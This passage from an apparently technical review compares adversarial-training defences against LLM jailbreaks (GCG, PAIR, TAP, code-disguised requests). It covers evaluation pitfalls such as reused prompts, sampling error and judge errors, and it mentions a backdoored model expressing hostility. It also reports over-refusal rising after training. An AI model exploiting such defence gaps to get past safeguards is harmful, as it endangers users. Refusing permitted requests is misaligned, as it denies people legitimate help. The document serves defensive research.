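| Mistral-7B, target-free LAT | 3.2 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 4.2% |

ReFAT scored better than targeted LAT on all seven attacks on Qwen and six on Mistral, but only two on Llama. The four earlier methods include PGD on activations, two kinds of ablation, and embedding perturbations around generated prompts, but their averages are within two points of one another on every model.

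None of the four did much against requests disguised as code. They lowered the original scores by only 12% to 19%, and most of the scores stayed near 20. In the DeepRefusal paper, however, another attack of this kind, CodeAttack, almost never worked on Llama 3 after training. The attacks and measures differ, but the results show that protection against one code disguise doesn't guarantee protection against another.

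Target-free LAT had the best score in 20 of the 21 comparisons. Chen and colleagues used the same base model and the same type of added matrices for every method, but they describe searching over settings only for their own. Its lead could shrink if someone tuned the other methods as carefully.

Llama's over-refusal rate on OR-Bench rose from 10.0% to 38.4% after targeted LAT and to 29.9% after ReFAT, even though the training data included 1,000 borderline requests from that benchmark. Yu and colleagues, who tested on XSTest, had found almost no over-refusal in the same model after ReFAT. OR-Bench may be harder than XSTest, but part of ReFAT's robustness in this comparison may come from the model refusing more requests in general.

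### How the rankings compare

The better surrogate depends on the model and the attack, and sometimes on which team runs the test. On Llama 3, LAT did better than ReFAT against GCG in both chatbot studies. The two studies had different results for attacks that rewrite the request. Yu and colleagues found ReFAT far ahead under PAIR (11.5% versus 20.7%), while Chen and colleagues found LAT slightly ahead under TAP (7.8 versus 9.1). PAIR and TAP are similar attacks and the base model is the same, so the difference probably comes from how each team trained or obtained its models.

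The surrogates compare well with R2D2 in most of these tests. On Llama 3, GCG succeeded about twice as often after R2D2 training as after CAT or LAT, even though R2D2 trains on GCG attacks. The main exception is PasswordMatch, but R2D2 was also competitive against GCG in Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison.

R2D2 gives each suffix only a fraction of a full GCG search, so comparisons with it don't show that a surrogate can replace an unlimited gradient search. R2D2 is also sensitive to its settings. Yu and colleagues used the published settings, which Mazeika and colleagues had chosen for a model from the Mistral family, and R2D2 cut GCG's success rate by 64% on Mistral but by only 17% on Llama 3. When Yu and colleagues changed the settings slightly, performance often dropped severely. They gave up on training Gemma with R2D2 because of memory problems and instability.

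The three studies show that PGD and ablation can match or beat a text search run with limited compute. None of the studies trained a model against full-length searches, so they didn't measure how much protection is lost by using the surrogates instead.

### Rerunning attacks on the trained model

An attack such as GCG adapts its prompt to one set of weights. If researchers find prompts on the original model and reuse them on the adversarially trained one, the attacks may fail just because the weights have changed. An attacker with access to the new model would search for new prompts. Reused prompts can therefore make a weak defence look strong, much as image networks with catastrophic overfitting looked strong under the attack used to train them.

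He and colleagues state that they ran every attack on the complete trained model and that their GCG search used gradients computed through the correction their method adds.

Yu and colleagues don't say outright that they reran the attacks, but two things suggest they did. First, they say they tuned their settings on a few requests because running GCG on all 400 would have taken too much compute. Compute would hardly have mattered if they were reusing finished prompts, since they would only have needed to generate replies. Second, ordinary refusal training left GCG's success rate on Llama 3 essentially unchanged, at 28.3% compared with 27.1%, whereas old suffixes would probably have lost some of their effect on the new weights.

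Chen and colleagues describe generating a response to "each attack prompt" but don't say which model the prompts were found on. This matters for GCG, TAP and AutoDAN, which search for prompts using feedback from a model. It matters much less for translated requests, because a translation isn't fitted to any particular weights. If the team reused GCG prompts found on the original models, the low GCG scores after training would make every method look more robust than it is, and searching for new prompts on the trained models could change the ranking.

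Rerunning an attack is a weak test if the search is short. He and colleagues gave GCG ten rounds with 128 candidates each, or 1,280 candidates per example, while a standard attack on a chatbot tests about 256,000. Their attack only had to flip a label, which is easier than obtaining a harmful answer, and it succeeded on at least 92% of examples before adversarial training. After training, though, a longer search might find suffixes that the short one missed. The researchers recommend testing with more compute and with attacks designed around the defence.

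One of their results shows that GCG can miss a weakness. On Qwen, random suffixes broke the pruned-search model on 38% of reviews, compared with only 26% for GCG. He and colleagues think the random suffixes exploited a tendency to label negative reviews as positive. An attack's success rate is a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve, so such an attacker could break this model on at least 38% of reviews.

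Circuit breakers are a defence that disrupts a model's activations on harmful requests. The reported success rates of embedding attacks against this defence were 15.7% on one model and 9.6% on another. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) found that the rate rose to 100% on both models under a stronger test.

### One LAT model and several retrained ones

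The LAT row in Yu and colleagues' table isn't a controlled comparison. They downloaded that model because they had limited resources. Its training requests, refusals and harmless data all differed from those used for the other rows, so the gap between LAT and ReFAT may reflect the data as well as the perturbation. They also had no LAT version of Mistral or Gemma.

Their figures for the downloaded model are also much higher than those its developers reported. The table compares three tests of LAT on Llama 3 8B. Sheshadri and colleagues' figures are averages over three training runs with both embedding and latent perturbations. Chen and colleagues report average scores rather than success rates.

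| Test | LAT model | GCG: original | GCG: after LAT | Rewriting attack: original | Rewriting attack: after LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Their own | 19.7% | 0.9% | 8.9% (PAIR) | 3.3% |
| Yu and colleagues | Downloaded | 27.1% | 9.1% | 29.9% (PAIR) | 20.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Retrained | 29.8 | 4.5 | 21.2 (TAP) | 7.8 |

The original model did worse in Yu and colleagues' tests too, with PAIR succeeding against it more than three times as often as in Sheshadri and colleagues' test. But LAT also cut PAIR's success rate by a smaller share, 31% compared with 63% in Sheshadri and colleagues' test. The requests, judges and attack settings all differed, and the published results don't show which mattered most.

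Two other teams retrained LAT in 2026 as a baseline for their own methods. The fail-closed team's results on Llama 3 were closer than the other team's to those of LAT's developers, although over-refusal may partly explain this.

The second team, in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, trained four models with LAT, using the original procedure and data. The team tested them on 4,848 prompts, made by applying 12 fixed jailbreaks to 404 requests. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a template, and others reword it to be more persuasive. LAT made three of the four models safer than the team's own method did, even at that method's safest settings. On the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods were about equally safe, but LAT did markedly more damage to the model's usefulness, measured by its knowledge, fluency and ability to follow instructions.

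This is useful support for LAT because it comes from developers of a competing defence and covers models that LAT's developers hadn't tested. However, the 12 jailbreaks don't include GCG, and none adapts to the trained model. The result is therefore better evidence of protection against prompts that circulate online than against a determined attacker.

### Sampling error

Even a well-designed test gives only an estimate, because it uses a limited number of requests. If the true success rate is p and the test has n independent requests, the standard error of the measured rate is

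$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a success rate of 10%, the standard error is 4.7 percentage points with 40 requests, 3.0 with 100 and 1.5 with 400. The main CAT and MixAT tests use 40 requests, so a measured 10% in them is compatible with true rates from a few percent to about 20%.

Comparing two methods adds their errors together:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

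In Yu and colleagues' test of GCG on Llama 3, LAT's 9.1% and ReFAT's 13.3% differ by 4.2 points, with a standard error of 2.2. That is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. ReFAT's lead over CAT under PAIR on the same model is also about 1.9 standard errors, and its leads under GCG are 1.2 on Mistral and 1.4 on Gemma. But ReFAT and CAT differ by more than seven standard errors under PAIR on Mistral, and R2D2 trails CAT by about four under GCG on Llama 3.

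These calculations treat the two samples as independent, but both methods were tested on the same 400 requests, so the standard error depends on how many requests broke only one of the models. LAT's rate corresponds to about 36 requests that broke the model, and ReFAT's to about 53. If all 36 were among the 53, 17 requests would have broken only the ReFAT model and none only the LAT model, and the gap would be about 4.1 standard errors (17/√17). If no request broke both models, 89 would have broken only one, and the gap would be about 1.8 standard errors (17/√89). The overlap isn't published, so the gap could be anywhere between 1.8 and 4.1 standard errors.

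For a difference between 10% and 15% to reach two standard errors, each method needs about 350 independent requests, more than most of these tests used. In He and colleagues' test with 100 reviews, LAT scored 14% on Pythia and both CAT and R2D2 scored 19%, a difference of less than one standard error. LAT's lead over CAT on Qwen, 10% against 35%, is more than four standard errors.

Chen and colleagues' table gives no standard errors. If they used all 400 text behaviours in HarmBench, the standard error of a difference between two scores near 9 would be at most about 2 points. On Qwen, ReFAT's leads over targeted LAT range from 0.5 to 2.7 points. ReFAT did better on all seven attacks, but the results are not independent, because every attack targeted the same two trained models. If one of the two training runs happened to go well, that model would do better against all seven attacks.

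Testing with more requests can't remove this variation between training runs. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, the PAIR rate after LAT on Llama 3 had a standard error of 1.0 point over three runs, which implies that single runs typically differed from the average by about 1.7 points. Repeating the attack can change the rate even more, as the MixAT team's three PAIR attacks on one CAT-trained model showed. Yu and colleagues report one figure per method and attack, so a four-point gap between two of their methods could easily change if they trained and attacked again.

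ReFAT's settings were chosen by comparing variants on only 40 requests. The standard error was almost five points, so the variant that scored best may have done so partly by luck. This would make the choice of settings less reliable, but it could inflate the final scores only if the tuning requests were also in the final test. The paper's main text gives HarmBench as the source of the 40 requests, while its appendix gives AdvBench, and the final test drew on both.

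### Judge errors

All of these chatbot tests use language models to judge whether an answer is harmful. Sheshadri and colleagues checked some of the answers that their StrongREJECT judge had marked as successful attacks. They estimate that in some cases most may have been false positives, even though the judge's developers designed it to avoid them. The true success rates may therefore be lower than the published ones.

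False positives matter most when a model is robust. If t is the true success rate, s the share of harmful answers the judge catches, and f the share of safe answers it wrongly marks as harmful, the reported rate is

$$q=s\,t+f\,(1-t)$$

Suppose the judge catches every harmful answer but also marks 5% of safe ones as harmful. A defence with a true attack success rate of 1% would have a reported rate of about 6%, and more than four-fifths of the apparent successes would be false. A defence with a true rate of 5% would have a reported rate of 9.8%, which is less than twice the first defence's reported rate even though its true rate is five times as high.

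If the judge makes the same errors on both models, their order stays the same, because

$$q_1-q_2=(s-f)(t_1-t_2)$$

and s is larger than f for any useful judge. But the errors may differ between defences. A judge could mistake the friendly openings of a ReFAT-trained model under ablation for compliance. A model that refuses with a fixed sentence gives the judge an easier task. An error rate of 2% on one model and 5% on the other would be enough to create most of a four-point gap.

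Yu and colleagues used three judges, which makes their results less dependent on the faults of any one, but they published only the average. ReFAT's 13.3% under GCG could mean that all three judges agreed, or that one marked 40% of the answers as harmful and the others none. Separate rates would show whether LAT's lead over ReFAT holds with each judge.

Judges can also miss bad behaviour. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, tested circuit breakers on a model with a planted backdoor that made it output a hostile phrase. Automatic scoring suggested the defence had disrupted the backdoor, but when the researchers read the answers, they found the model sometimes expressed the same hostility in different words.
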